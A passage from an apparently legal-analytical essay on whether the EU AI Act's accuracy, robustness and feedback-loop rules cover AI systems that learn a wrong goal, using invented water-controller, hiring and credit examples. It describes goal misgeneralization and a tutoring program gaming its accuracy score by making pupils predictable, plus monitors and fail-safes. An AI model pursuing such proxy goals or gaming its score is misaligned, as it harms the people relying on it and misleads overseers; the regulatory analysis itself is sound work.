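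The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists, among the contents of the instructions for use, any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy or robustness, so a number alone is not enough. The water company doesn't know that its controller has learned to follow the gauge, but it knows that every simulated district followed the gauge and can foresee that cities build new mains. It should therefore warn the utility that it has not tested the controller on other kinds of network.

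Recital 74 urges providers to avoid misleading statements. "Central gauge on target 99% of the time" would be true but would mislead a utility that took it as a measure of protection. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of compliance questions for hiring systems, asks whether the deployer can understand the declared accuracy. It also asks providers that build on another company's general-purpose model how they will keep accuracy appropriate to the intended purpose. The model's score on general questions, for example, would reveal little about whether a hiring program built on it picks applicants who would do the job well.

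### How engineers measure robustness

The usual measure of robustness, as Nolte and colleagues describe it, compares a system's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on altered data:

$$\text{loss} = A_{\text{ordinary}} - A_{\text{altered}}$$

ISO's (2025) draft standard on neural networks treats a system as robust in a given respect if the loss under altered inputs stays below a threshold that the testers set in advance. The alterations can include bad weather in images, background noise in speech or worn sensors.

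*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "robustness of what" from "robustness to what". Testers must decide which aspect of performance has to remain stable and which changes it has to withstand. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) similarly describes robustness testing as checking for specified acceptable behaviour under defined changes. For the water controller, testers might have to choose whether performance must remain stable at the gauge or in the districts, and whether it must withstand sensor noise or a new main.

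A wrong goal affects the loss only if the altered data include cases in which the wrong goal and the intended one require different actions. Sensor noise makes the controller a little clumsier, just as it would a controller with the right goal, but it does not create such cases. Likewise, the 100,000 varied levels in CoinRun did not reveal the wrong goal because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

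ISO requires testers to specify the alterations beforehand, so someone has to think of the right alteration. It recommends starting from the system's intended domain and breaking down the conditions that can occur there. Engineers who did this for growing cities could well think of including a new main. ISO's other approach starts from problems observed in the field, so it would probably lead to the same test only after two districts had lost their protection.

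Pursuing the wrong goal would even raise a system's score on some robustness tests. ISO defines "stability" as keeping the output unchanged when the input changes in a specified way, which is sensible if the change is a typing error in a text. But if testers altered the pressure readings from two districts and checked that the valves did not move, a controller that ignored those readings would get a perfect score.

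Another of ISO's examples suggests a better test. Testers add a positive phrase to a text and check that software that judges the text's mood does not become less confident that the mood is positive. The water company could lower one district's reading, leave the gauge reading unchanged, and check whether the controller opens that district's valve. This might reveal before the sale that the controller relies on the gauge, without simulating any particular new main. But a controller that passed could still fail in other ways, because testers would have checked only a few artificial readings.

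### The water controller in figures

The following figures are invented. A "district-hour" is one hour in one district, and it counts as safe if the pressure stays within the safe range for the whole hour. All ten districts do equally well in the tests. The two districts that later get a new main have 2% of the city's residents.

| Metric | Ordinary test | Test with sensor noise | City after the extension |
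|---|---|---|---|
| Safe district-hours, all ten districts | 99% | 98% | 79.2% |
| Safe hours in the worst district | 99% | 98% | 0% |
| Safe hours in the median district | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Safe hours, weighted by residents | 99% | 98% | 97.0% |
| Hours with the central gauge on target | 99% | 98% | 99% |

After the extension, eight districts are still safe 99% of the time and two are never safe, so the average is (8 × 99% + 2 × 0%) / 10 = 79.2%.

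Before the sale, the company has only the figures in the two test columns, which are the same for every metric. It could choose the best possible metric, find a loss of one point, and truthfully declare that the controller is accurate and withstands sensor noise. It would have to simulate an extended network to get figures like those in the last column.

The choice of metric matters once the network changes. The average over all district-hours falls by 19.8 points and the figure for the worst district by 99, so either would reveal the problem. The gauge figure and the figure for the median district do not fall. The figure weighted by residents falls by only two points, which a company might accept if its limit was three. A public utility might reasonably weight by residents because it cares about the number of people at risk, but the few who live in the two districts have no protection.

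Even the average of 79.2% could mislead an engineer, because it would be the same if the controller regulated every district badly, leaving each unsafe about a fifth of the time. Separate figures for each district show that the controller regulates eight of them very well and fails completely in the other two. Similarly, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting metrics separately because a combined score makes it hard to see what the provider prioritised. But separate figures require more thresholds, and someone still has to decide how strict each should be.

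Monitoring after the sale would help too. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists methods for checking robustness under Article 15, including drift detection, or watching for changes in the data a system receives. An alarm could warn the utility as soon as two districts stopped following the gauge. But the company would have to monitor the relationship between readings, because each reading might look normal on its own.

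### When the figures are bad from the start

The company rewarded the gauge-only controller only for a steady gauge and trained it in an exact copy of a city where two districts had always had their own main. With the same invented figures, 79.2% of district-hours are safe in an ordinary test. Sensor noise lowers the safe share to 98% in the eight protected districts and the overall average to 78.4%. That average falls by 0.8 points, compared with one point for the original controller.

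The worse controller therefore looks slightly more robust, because it has no protection to lose in two of its districts. Tamponi and colleagues assume that a system has already shown adequate performance under standard conditions before anyone tests its robustness, which this controller has not. Its problem shows up in its accuracy, if the company measures pressure in the districts, but hardly at all in its robustness.

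*Governance-as-Code* (2026), a proposal for checking generative AI systems automatically, combines a limit on losses with a minimum level. It sets the score a system must reach as

$$\tau_{\text{deploy}} = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

where $\tau_{\text{baseline}}$ is the level of robustness the provider claims in its technical documentation, $\delta$ is the largest loss it will tolerate, and $\tau_{\text{floor}}$ is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or a harmonised standard.

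Suppose the floor is 95% of district-hours and the company tolerates a loss of two points. If it claims 99% for the original controller, the controller must score at least 97%. It passes with sensor noise and fails on the extended network. If the company honestly claims 79.2% for the gauge-only controller, the 95% floor applies and the controller fails. Without a floor, it would need only 77.2% and would pass.

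The formula does not help if the company measures the gauge instead of the districts, because both controllers would then pass every time. *Governance-as-Code* admits that some subjectivity remains and aims only to make it visible to an auditor.

### Accuracy for groups and for the intended purpose

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the technical documentation must contain, and several points are relevant to a system that pursues a wrong goal. Point 2 requires the provider to state what the system is "designed to optimise for" and to include its metrics and signed, dated test reports. Point 3 requires the overall expected accuracy "in relation to its intended purpose", the accuracy for specific persons or groups, and a list of foreseeable unintended outcomes.

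Annex IV requires the provider to state what the system is designed to optimise for. For the gauge-only controller, the company would have to write "a steady central gauge" in the same documentation as an intended purpose of protecting every district, and an inspector could see the mismatch without running a test. For the original controller, the company would correctly write "safe pressure in all ten districts", because that is what it designed the controller to optimise for. The inspector could not tell from this statement that the controller had learned a different goal.

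Accuracy figures for each group could reveal differences that an average hides, but it is unclear whether Annex IV requires them for the controller. It refers to groups of people "on which the system is intended to be used". That wording fits job applicants or patients, but the company uses its controller on pipes. An authority could argue that the residents of each district count as such groups because the controller serves them. It would have a stronger argument under the requirement to state accuracy in relation to the intended purpose, since the company's documents promise protection in every district.

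The group figures fit the hiring program better, but providers may report them for the wrong groups. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company tests the program on 1,000 applicants. For 950 of them, ability and the misleading trait go together, and the program judges 98% of them correctly. For the other 50, ability and the trait diverge, and it judges only 10% correctly. Its overall accuracy is 93.6%. Separate figures for women and men may reveal a problem if the trait is more common among men, but they may not if the trait is a style of writing a CV, because the misjudged applicants are then spread across all the usual groups.

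Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a test set representing every combination of sex, ethnicity, age and medical outcome has to be very large, so developers often balance each characteristic separately and may miss a failure in a particular combination. A company that doesn't know which trait its program relies on is even less likely to include enough of the right applicants.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* proposes a method that does not require the provider to choose groups. The provider trains many versions of a program with similar overall accuracy and compares their answers for each person. If $n_1$ versions would accept an applicant and $n_0$ would reject her, the conflict ratio is

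$$c = \frac{\min(n_1, n_0)}{n_1 + n_0}$$

If 60 of 200 versions accept an applicant and 140 reject her, the ratio is 0.3. The ratio peaks at 0.5, when the versions split evenly. A deployer can calculate the ratio for a new applicant without knowing the right answer.

The paper's method is meant to find people for whom a program's answer is unreliable, but it could also reveal some wrong goals. If some versions learned to judge ability and others the trait, they would disagree about applicants who had only one of the two. In an experiment with artificial data, the researchers knew in advance which cases should divide the models evenly. Even 10,000 models trained on the same sample mostly agreed with one another and missed much of the conflict. Only 200 models, each trained on a different random selection from that sample, were needed to come close to the true ratios.

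But a random selection cannot add a kind of applicant that the records lack. If the training method strongly favours the trait, all 200 versions may rely on it, and they will agree while being wrong. The ratio would then be zero for the applicants whose cases most needed a warning. A low conflict ratio is therefore weak evidence that a program has learned the right goal.

### Does "perform consistently" cover a wrong goal?

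Article 15(1) also requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently" in accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle. An authority relying on this phrase could compare what the system achieved in testing with what it achieves later. It would not have to show, as it would under paragraph 4, that a wrong goal is an error, a fault or an inconsistency in the environment.

The Act does not define consistent performance. Nolte and colleagues suggest it could mean that performance varies little over time. On that reading, whether the original controller is consistent depends on what the company measures. The controller meets its wrong goal, keeping the gauge on target, 99% of the time both before and after the extension, but safe district-hours, which measure its purpose, fall from 99% to 79.2%.

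The Act's wording supports the second measure. Article 9(6) requires testing to ensure that high-risk systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose". Recital 74 also refers to the intended purpose when it calls for consistent performance. No provision measures consistency against an objective a system learned in training.

A company can breach paragraph 1 on the day of sale by designing a controller whose accuracy depends on a feature of the network that customers are likely to change. If the intended purpose covered extended networks, a simulation of one would be enough to show the breach, and an authority would not have to prove what the controller had learned.

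The company's best reply is that being consistent over time differs from being consistent under all conditions. A kitchen scale that gives correct weights for twenty years is consistent even though it can't weigh a truck. "Lifecycle" might refer to ageing and software updates, and in an unchanged network the controller would work as well after ten years as on its first day. But a kitchen scale has a stated maximum, and the company promised protection in every district with no exception for extensions. A new water main in a growing city is also foreseeable, and *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* takes the EU's general guidance on product rules to mean that providers are responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses, but not for arbitrary uses far from the training data.

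The phrase also leaves unclear how large a change in performance it allows. It lacks the words "as possible", which soften the duty in paragraph 4. Taken literally, it would prohibit even the one-point loss from sensor noise, and no real system could comply. A court would have to allow some variation, probably by asking whether accuracy remained at an appropriate level. The exact limit would be debatable, but a fall of 19.8 points that leaves two districts with no protection would be hard to defend.

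For the original controller, this makes paragraph 1 a firmer basis than paragraph 4. A case under paragraph 1 requires a measurable fall in accuracy and a clear statement of purpose, which are both easier to prove than a fault in the learned parameters. The authority would still have to insist on measuring the districts, because it would find no inconsistency if it accepted the gauge as the accuracy metric.

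The requirement of consistency does not cover the gauge-only controller, because it protects eight of ten districts in both the simulation and the city. An authority would have to rely on the other half of paragraph 1 and argue that 79.2% is not an appropriate level of accuracy. The average alone might not persuade a court, since 79.2% could be respectable for a system with a harder task, so the authority should point to the two districts at 0%. The company would also struggle to claim that its figure reflected the state of the art if an ordinary controller that responds to each district's own reading could protect all ten.

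## Do the rules on feedback loops cover a goal that goes wrong through learning?

The water controller stopped learning before the company sold it. The last part of Article 15(4) has a separate rule for high-risk systems that keep learning, and it does not use the words "errors, faults or inconsistencies". In the European Commission's published text, the rule has three conditions. The system must continue to learn after it goes on the market or into service, its outputs must be "possibly biased", and those outputs must risk influencing its input for future operations.

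The provider must then eliminate or reduce that risk as far as possible and deal with any loop that remains. Because the rule covers "possibly" biased outputs, an authority does not have to prove that the outputs were biased.

The rule addresses how a system's outputs affect its later inputs, not the system's goal. A company could comply by keeping the system's outputs out of its later training data. That would stop a wrong goal from developing through the loop, but it would not correct one the system already had when it was sold.

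### A loop in credit scoring

In Recital 67, which concerns the quality of data sets, the lawmakers warn of biases that "gradually increase" and so amplify existing discrimination, particularly against vulnerable groups. These biases can come from historical data or arise once people use the system in the real world.

Credit scoring is a standard example, and the Act treats it as high-risk. Suppose 90% of applicants in both the north and the south of a city would repay a loan. A lender's program estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and approves those at 85% or higher. The early records contain only 20 loans from the south, and by bad luck four of those borrowers didn't repay. The program therefore estimates that southern applicants have an 80% chance of repaying and rejects them.

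The lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. The next year's records therefore contain thousands of new loans from the north and none from the south, so the program's estimate for the south stays at 80% however long it keeps learning. Nolte and colleagues call this selection bias, meaning that the new data no longer represent the whole population.

The rejections can also change the applicants. Some borrow elsewhere at higher rates, fall behind on their payments and end up with worse credit files. If the share of southern applicants who would repay falls to 84%, even a perfectly accurate program with the same limit would reject them, as the original program did by mistake.

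This loop can produce a wrong goal even though every record is accurate. The lender wanted the program to find people who will repay, and gave it correct feedback on every loan. A northern address was at first only a weak proxy for repaying. Southern borrowers who repay would show that the proxy is wrong, but the program's own decisions keep them out of the records. In CoinRun, the researchers had left out the levels that separated the coin from the right-hand end, whereas here the program itself removes the cases that would separate a northern address from repaying.

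The remedy is similar too. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in a small share of levels greatly reduced the problem, and the lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants its program would reject. It would lose money on some of these loans, but it would learn how many southern borrowers repay. Article 15(4) calls for this kind of mitigation measure. The credit program meets all three conditions of the rule, so an authority could act against the feedback loop without having to show what goal the program had learned.

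### The agent that cut down its forest

Shah and colleagues ran an experiment in which a system's own learning led it into trouble. They placed an agent on a simulated grid of 10 by 10 squares with ten trees and gave it a reward of 1 for each tree it chopped down. New trees grew back faster if more trees were standing. With $n$ trees left, the chance of a new one was

$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\ 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(11)}\right)$$

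The chance was about 29% with nine trees, 17% with three and 9% with one, but it was one in a million with none. To get the most reward in the long run, an agent therefore had to leave most of the trees alone when there were few.

The agent acted and learned continuously in an environment that was never reset, so the effects of its actions persisted. Most experiments with such agents reset the environment after each attempt. The researchers ran the agent in 256 copies of the grid at once.

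At first the agent moved at random and rarely hit a tree, so there were usually ten trees. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose and the number of trees fell. It kept chopping when only one, two or three were left, and most of the grids lost all their trees. For a long time after that, the agent got almost no reward. Then it learned to spare the last few trees, and the forest recovered. By the end it mostly left the trees alone when there were six or fewer and chopped when there were seven or more. There were usually between six and nine trees standing.

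Shah and colleagues classify the agent just before the collapse as a case of goal misgeneralization. Until then, it had been so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more reward. Its experience was consistent with both chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible, and the two goals came to require different behavior only because the agent grew more skilled. The reward was correct throughout, and nobody changed the agent's surroundings from outside.

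One can object that the agent simply had not yet learned that forests run out. Shah and colleagues' own definition requires that a little tuning be enough to make a system pursue the intended goal, and this agent took a long time to recover. But part of the delay came from the bare grids, which left the agent with hardly anything to learn from.

The experiment also shows a drawback of simply removing the feedback loop. The agent's outputs shaped its later input, which led it to ruin the forest but also let it learn to stop. Its recovery depended on that one-in-a-million chance of a new tree. When the researchers set the chance to zero, the agent chopped down every tree and could never recover. A provider of a high-risk system still can't rely on later learning to fix the problem, because the people who depend on the system suffer in the meantime and some of the damage may be permanent.

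### When a system gains by changing people

The trees were part of the agent's surroundings, but people can also change in response to a system. Nolte and colleagues mention film recommendations, which change what viewers like and so affect what the system later recommends to them. Researchers call this performative prediction because the prediction helps create the data on which the system will later be judged.

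A formula makes the difference clear. Let $\theta$ be a model's settings, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the size of its mistake in a case $z$. Ordinary training assumes that the cases come from a fixed population $D$ and tries to make the average mistake small:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

If the model changes the population, $D$ depends on the model too:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

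Because $\theta$ now appears twice, the model can reduce the average mistake either by predicting people better or by making them easier to predict.

Suppose a school uses a program that chooses each pupil's exercises and predicts the pupil's next test mark, and the company scores the program on the accuracy of its predictions. The program could raise its score by finding out more about each pupil. It could also set such easy and repetitive exercises that everybody gets the same mark. The score rewards this even though the company never meant it to. Researchers call this a hidden incentive to shift the distribution.

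Whether the program responds to the incentive to make pupils predictable depends on how the company trains it. Training that rewards total accuracy over a whole term reinforces this behaviour, but training that scores each prediction separately and ignores how the exercises affect later marks does not. The company can also reintroduce the incentive without noticing if it runs several versions of the program and keeps the one with the best record at the end of term, because that version may have made its pupils the most predictable.

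This would be specification gaming, since the flaw is in the score. The program's outputs influence its later input. But if it gives every pupil the same dull exercises, those outputs are not obviously biased.

### Does a wrong goal produce "biased" outputs?

In everyday speech, a biased decision is one that treats some people unfairly. Recital 67 mostly uses the word this way, referring to discrimination and vulnerable groups. Nolte and colleagues add that researchers often study biased outputs in feedback loops as a fairness problem, and that a different community has traditionally studied robustness. On this narrow reading, the rule covers the credit program if the rejected addresses follow ethnic lines, and perhaps if they don't, but it covers few wrong goals in industrial systems.

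The Act's wording supports a broader reading, in which a bias can be a skew that endangers people, even if it has nothing to do with sex or ethnicity. In the part of the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the biases that need attention include those likely to affect people's health and safety, as well as those that harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. *Article 10*, which governs data sets, lists the same three harms, and both texts add that feedback loops make the problem especially important. Lawmakers repeated this wording in 2026 in the Digital Omnibus, published on EUR-Lex. It added an Article 4a that allows companies, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data to detect such biases.

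This matters for a version of the water controller that keeps learning. Suppose it sends too little water to two districts at busy times. Residents start filling buckets at night, so they draw less water during the day. The controller's later readings show low daytime demand there, and it learns to send even less. Its outputs consistently disadvantage the same people and put their health at risk. A court could reasonably call these outputs biased, and the case easily meets the rule's other conditions.

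Suppose instead that the controller learns to keep the pressure steady by opening a valve from a reserve tank. As with chopping trees, the more it does this, the better it works, until the tank is empty and all ten districts lose pressure together. The controller has influenced its own later input and learned a wrong goal in the process, but it has not treated anyone worse than anyone else.

Statisticians use "bias" for any systematic error, and in that sense the controller's valve settings were biased because they always drew too much from the tank. If a court accepted that meaning, the rule would cover almost every wrong goal that develops through a loop. But "biased" would then add very little, since the lawmakers could have written "wrong outputs". The recital's concern with particular persons and groups also counts against that meaning. An authority dealing with the empty tank would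 do better to rely on the general duty in paragraph 1 or the first sentence of paragraph 4, neither of which requires bias.

### Systems that stop learning

Nolte and colleagues limit the rule on feedback loops to "online learning", in which a model keeps updating its parameters as new data arrive.

A system can change its own conditions without learning anything new, and this can expose a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues show this with a game in which an agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 when a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, and when a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear. The researchers trained one agent in games of only 25 moves. Monsters were almost always present in these games, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible.

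They then let the trained agent play games of 200 moves. It often destroyed all the monsters early. The shields were then useless, but it kept collecting them and got fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer games. The agent had created the new conditions itself by playing well. Agents trained in games of 100 moves did not have the problem, because their training had already included play after the monsters were gone.

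If that agent were a high-risk product, the rule on feedback loops would not apply to it. Nolte and colleagues argue that paragraph 1 might still apply. A fixed model's outputs can change the population it deals with, and its accuracy can then fall because it doesn't adapt. Paragraph 1 makes no exception for systems that have stopped learning.

The specific rule on feedback loops requires providers of systems that learn to design against a particular danger, even if accuracy has not yet suffered. A provider could argue that because lawmakers limited this rule to learning systems, a general duty should not be used to cover feedback loops in other systems. But that limit gives no reason to excuse a fixed system whose accuracy has fallen.

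### Retraining and agents with memory

Many systems fall between fixed and constantly learning because they are retrained from time to time. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by the regulation research centre CERRE, discusses a retailer whose human resources department periodically retrains its hiring program on the last twelve months of applications. The paper notes that such retraining may slightly shift the program's performance for different groups of people, and leaves open whether this is routine maintenance. Apple and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series the paper belongs to.

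If the new training data include the program's own recommendations, the loop is the same as in credit scoring. Recital 128 explains "learn" as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and a training run that an employee starts once a year is not automatic. But the recital explains a different article, and the word "automatically" does not appear in Article 15(4). If a court required learning to be automatic, a provider could avoid the rule by having an employee start each training run. It would make more sense to ask whether the provider designed the system to learn from its own results.

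Agents built on language models are harder to classify. Such an agent may write notes about a finished task and read them before the next one, while its model's parameters stay the same. Suppose a recruitment agent ranks applicants for a company. A manager happens to choose two graduates of the same university, and the agent notes that the company prefers that university. It then ranks more of that university's graduates at the top of the list. The manager, who reads only the top of the list, chooses more of them, and the agent records the preference with more certainty. This is literally a feedback loop, since the agent reads its own output before the next task.

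If learning means updating parameters, as Nolte and colleagues describe it, this agent does not continue to learn and the rule does not apply. The agent does learn if learning means automatically adapting how it carries out its functions, because it now ranks people differently without being told to.

Two good reasons support the second meaning. First, Article 15 refers to systems that continue to learn, not to models, and the stored notes are part of the system. Second, a wrong goal can arise without any change to the parameters. Gopher, the language model that asked users "What's 6?", learned to always ask a question from ten sample dialogues in its input. Notes from earlier tasks could have the same effect.

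A program that remembers a customer's address also stores something and uses it later, but few people would call that learning. A court could distinguish stored facts that a system looks up from stored experience that changes how it does its work. The agent's note about the university is the second kind, although real agents will produce many notes that are hard to classify. Until the Commission or a court decides, a careful provider would treat an agent with this kind of memory as a system that continues to learn.

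### Changes planned in advance

A high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment before sale, in which the provider or an outside body checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Paragraph 4 of *Article 43*, as published online by the European Commission, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. The Omnibus has amended Article 43, and the Commission warns that its online text does not yet show the changes.

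If every change required a new assessment, a system that learns every day would need one every day. Article 43(4) therefore exempts changes to a learning system and its performance that the provider determined in advance, at the first assessment, and described in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, because anything beyond them could create new risks.

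For example, the water company could plan for its learning controller to adjust how quickly it opens the valves, as long as the pressure stays safe at least 97% of the time in every district. If the controller later learned to neglect two districts, it would break that limit and lose the exemption. The change would probably also be a substantial modification, since the definition includes unplanned changes that affect a system's compliance with the requirements. The company would then have to assess the controller again as if it were a new product.

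The exemption applies only to the new assessment. A planned change that leads to a wrong goal can still breach Article 15, and having documented the danger would hardly be a defence. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. For systems such as the controller and the hiring program, Article 43 lets providers carry out that assessment themselves, so at first nobody outside the company checks whether the limits are too generous.

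Limits on performance can also fail to reveal a change in the system's goal. Suppose the learning controller starts by using the readings from all ten districts, and the pressure in every district follows the central gauge. Over several months it comes to rely on the gauge alone, because that is simpler and works just as well. Its goal has changed, but the pressure in every district is still safe 99% of the time. The controller breaks no limit, and no new assessment is due. Monitoring after sale would show nothing unusual either, although the Act's preamble, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls it key to dealing with the risks of systems that keep learning. The company would notice the change only if its plan also required engineers to keep repeating the test in which they lower a single district's reading.

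## What would "as resilient as possible" require against a wrong goal?

If a court decides that Article 15(4) covers wrong goals, providers must make their systems "as resilient as possible" against them. The steps this requires depend on which remedies exist, how well they work, and how much effort is enough.

### "Appropriate" or "as possible"?

In the European Commission's published text, Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of robustness, which suggests that a provider may stop once its system is good enough for its purpose. The requirement in Article 15(4) that systems be "as resilient as possible" seems stricter, because a provider would have to keep improving its system's resilience for as long as it can.

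Nolte and colleagues reconcile paragraphs 1 and 4 by treating paragraph 1 as a general principle that paragraph 4 makes more specific. On their reading, the appropriate level of robustness is "as resilient as possible", within limits they take from Articles 8 and 9.

The Commission's 2021 proposal required only that high-risk systems "shall be resilient". No system withstands every error, so a court would have had to decide how much resilience was enough. The final wording, "as resilient as possible", removes the impossible demand, which helps a provider that has tried everything. But it also makes it harder for a provider to argue that its system was resilient enough when another useful measure was available.

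Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, still requires systems only to be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues infer that the duty of robustness is stricter, perhaps because errors and faults are mostly within the provider's control while attackers are not. This reasoning fits a wrong goal fairly well, since the water company chose the simulation, the reward and the tests. But the company controlled only the training, and did not know what the controller had learned.

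### The state of the art and residual risk

Under Article 8(1), a provider must meet the requirements in light of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on risk management defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability, based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. According to a note, this means what people currently and generally accept as good practice. It does not necessarily include the latest research that is still experimental or technologically immature.

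Teichmann sometimes sets a higher standard and expects providers to keep comparing their solutions with the cutting edge. That is hard to reconcile with "generally acknowledged", because a method can be cutting-edge when only one laboratory has tried it and no one else has accepted it. He also describes the standard as what competent peers would do at present, which is closer to the Act. Either standard changes over time, so a risk that is acceptable today may become unacceptable once other companies learn to prevent it.

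Article 9(5) allows some risk to remain, as long as the provider can judge it acceptable. The draft standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify a level. Teichmann fills the gap with the safety engineering principle that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company must keep reducing a risk until the next step would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth.

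That principle does not appear in the Act. Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, with no exception for expensive measures. Article 9(4) calls for an appropriate balance, but Nolte and colleagues take this to mean balancing robustness against the Act's other requirements, not the provider's budget. Recital 64 supports Teichmann better, since it calls for measures to be proportionate as well as effective. A court would probably take cost into account, but cost would not excuse a company that left out a cheap and effective measure.

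The state of the art determines which measures an authority can expect, but whether the provider may sell the system depends on the residual risk. Teichmann discusses an AI system that balances the load on an electricity grid and might cause an outage in a very rare condition. If similar systems elsewhere can handle that condition, the provider has fallen behind the state of the art. If nobody knows how to handle it, the provider may argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

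But Teichmann also says that a provider should not deploy a system if even state-of-the-art measures leave an unacceptable risk. The grid operator can accept the unpreventable outage only because it is very rare. If no known method could stop a water controller from leaving two districts unprotected for months, the company would have to keep it off the market.

### Two controllers that learned the same thing

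Redundancy is the one technique that Article 15(4) names. Suppose a city installs two controllers, either of which can protect it alone, and each fails in 1% of situations. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of situations, or 0.01%. If both learned the same proxy from the same simulation, the second fails whenever the first does, so both fail in 1% of situations and the second controller adds no protection.

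Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Controllers may share only some of their weaknesses, but even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. Let $p$ be the chance that one controller fails and $\beta$ the share of its failures that come from a cause common to both. The chance that both fail is then roughly

$$P \approx \beta p + \left((1-\beta)p\right)^2$$

If $p$ is 1% and only a tenth of the failures are shared, the result is about 0.108%, nearly eleven times the figure for independent controllers. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause, so making the two controllers more reliable in other respects would hardly help.

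AESIA's guide illustrates redundancy with a program that helps Spanish police detect false crime reports. The provider runs it in data centres at several locations, so that a failure at one doesn't interrupt the service. This protects against a power cut, but if the program had learned to treat some harmless word as a sign of lying, it would misjudge the same honest reports at every data centre.

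The guide also describes a check with a different design. Engineers take reports already known to be true or false, count how often certain words occur in each, and use the counts to build a simple function that classifies those reports correctly. They then compare the program's answers with the function's. But the program and the function rely on the same collection of reports. If both picked up the same misleading word, their agreement would prove little.

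A useful second mechanism therefore needs a standard for correct behaviour that comes from a different source. The separately programmed check on each district's pressure has one, because engineers write its limits by hand. The check was not trained in the simulation, so it cannot have learned to follow the central gauge. It would still share the district pressure sensors with the controller, so a broken sensor could give both a wrong reading, and the company might have to duplicate the sensors too.

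### What should trigger the fail-safe?

The fail-safe mechanisms in Recital 75 react to "certain anomalies" or to operation outside "certain predetermined boundaries". Whether such a mechanism helps against a wrong goal depends on what the engineers set it to monitor. The table compares four possible triggers for the original controller and the gauge-only controller.

| Trigger | Original controller, after the extension | Gauge-only controller |
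|---|---|---|
| A single reading or valve movement unlike any in the simulation | Probably silent | Silent |
| The central gauge leaves its normal range | Silent | Silent |
| Readings no longer move together as they did in the simulation | Triggers | Silent |
| Pressure in any district nears an unsafe level | Triggers | Triggers |

An anomaly detector compares the present with the past. It can detect that the original controller's surroundings have changed, but the gauge-only controller has neglected the same two districts since its training, so its behaviour looks normal. The last trigger works for both because it is based on the outcome residents care about rather than the controller's past behaviour.

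The company still has to set the boundary well. Suppose dirty water can enter the pipes when pressure drops below 2 bar. A mechanism that reacts at 2 bar would act too late, and one that reacts at 4 bar might take over every time firefighters open a hydrant. The engineers could choose 2.5 bar and test whether that leaves enough time to move the valves.

They must also decide what happens after the system is interrupted. Interrupting it is safe only if doing nothing is safe. If a city's controller switches off, the pumps keep running with no protection against a burst main. AESIA recommends alerting the people responsible and shutting the system down automatically if nobody responds within a safe time. In the city's case, the simple check would also have to take over the valves, at least until an engineer arrived.

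AESIA bases part of its advice on a report by Lukas Gloor about "fail-safe" measures in AI safety. The idea is that preventing a few especially bad outcomes is easier than making sure every aspect of a system always works as intended. This approach suits the water company, which can list the pressures that endanger people but not every proxy its controller might have learned.

The hiring program is much harder to protect in this way because an employer learns whether applicants work well only months later, and only for those it hired. AESIA suggests that engineers can estimate a classifier's accuracy from its confidence when the correct answers are unavailable. But this method would give a high estimate for a program that confidently judges applicants by the wrong trait. No simple alarm can make up for the missing outcomes, so the provider has to do more before the sale.

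### Training for the intended goal

Besides backups, Recital 75 mentions technical solutions that prevent harmful or undesirable behaviour. The most direct one is to train the system so that it learns the right goal. In CoinRun, for example, moving the coin in only 2% of the training levels made the agent go wrong far less often.

Varied training is already good practice. AESIA advises the provider of a speech recognition system to use a dataset large and diverse enough to cover accents, background noise and technical vocabulary. The water company could similarly simulate networks in which one or more districts have their own supply. This would cost little compared with building the simulator and require no new science.

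As with robustness tests, the company needs to choose the right conditions to vary in training. The law can't reasonably require it to think of every possible proxy, but it can require the company to vary the conditions covered by its own promises. For example, if the company advertises the controller as suitable for growing cities, it should include growing cities in the training.

As Teichmann notes, Recital 65 says providers should not have to give a system specific additional training to deal with foreseeable misuse. The company could reasonably rely on this if it had clearly excluded extended networks and the utility had used the controller on one anyway. The recital doesn't help the company when the extended network is part of the intended purpose, because using the controller there is not misuse.

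### Testing for the intended goal

Tests can also check whether a system reaches the right answers for the right reasons. AESIA calls this property "relevance" and says either a human operator or an automatic comparison with validated references can assess it. In the hiring program, an expert might find that a CV's layout affects the ranking more than the applicant's experience does.

AESIA warns that two models can rely on different inputs and both be valid. It suggests settling these differences with a procedure such as a vote. A vote is risky when all the models learned from the same records, because the majority may have learned the proxy.

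The police program shows how much a test's design matters. Its provider worries that certain keywords could make the program misclassify a report, so the provider randomly changes 5% of the words in a report and checks whether the answer changes. If a single word causes the mistake, each altered copy has about a 5% chance of changing that word. The chance that $n$ copies all miss it is $0.95^n$, which is about 36% for twenty copies and 5% for sixty. An engineer who already suspected the word could test it by changing it in one copy, but random changes might find a word that nobody suspected.

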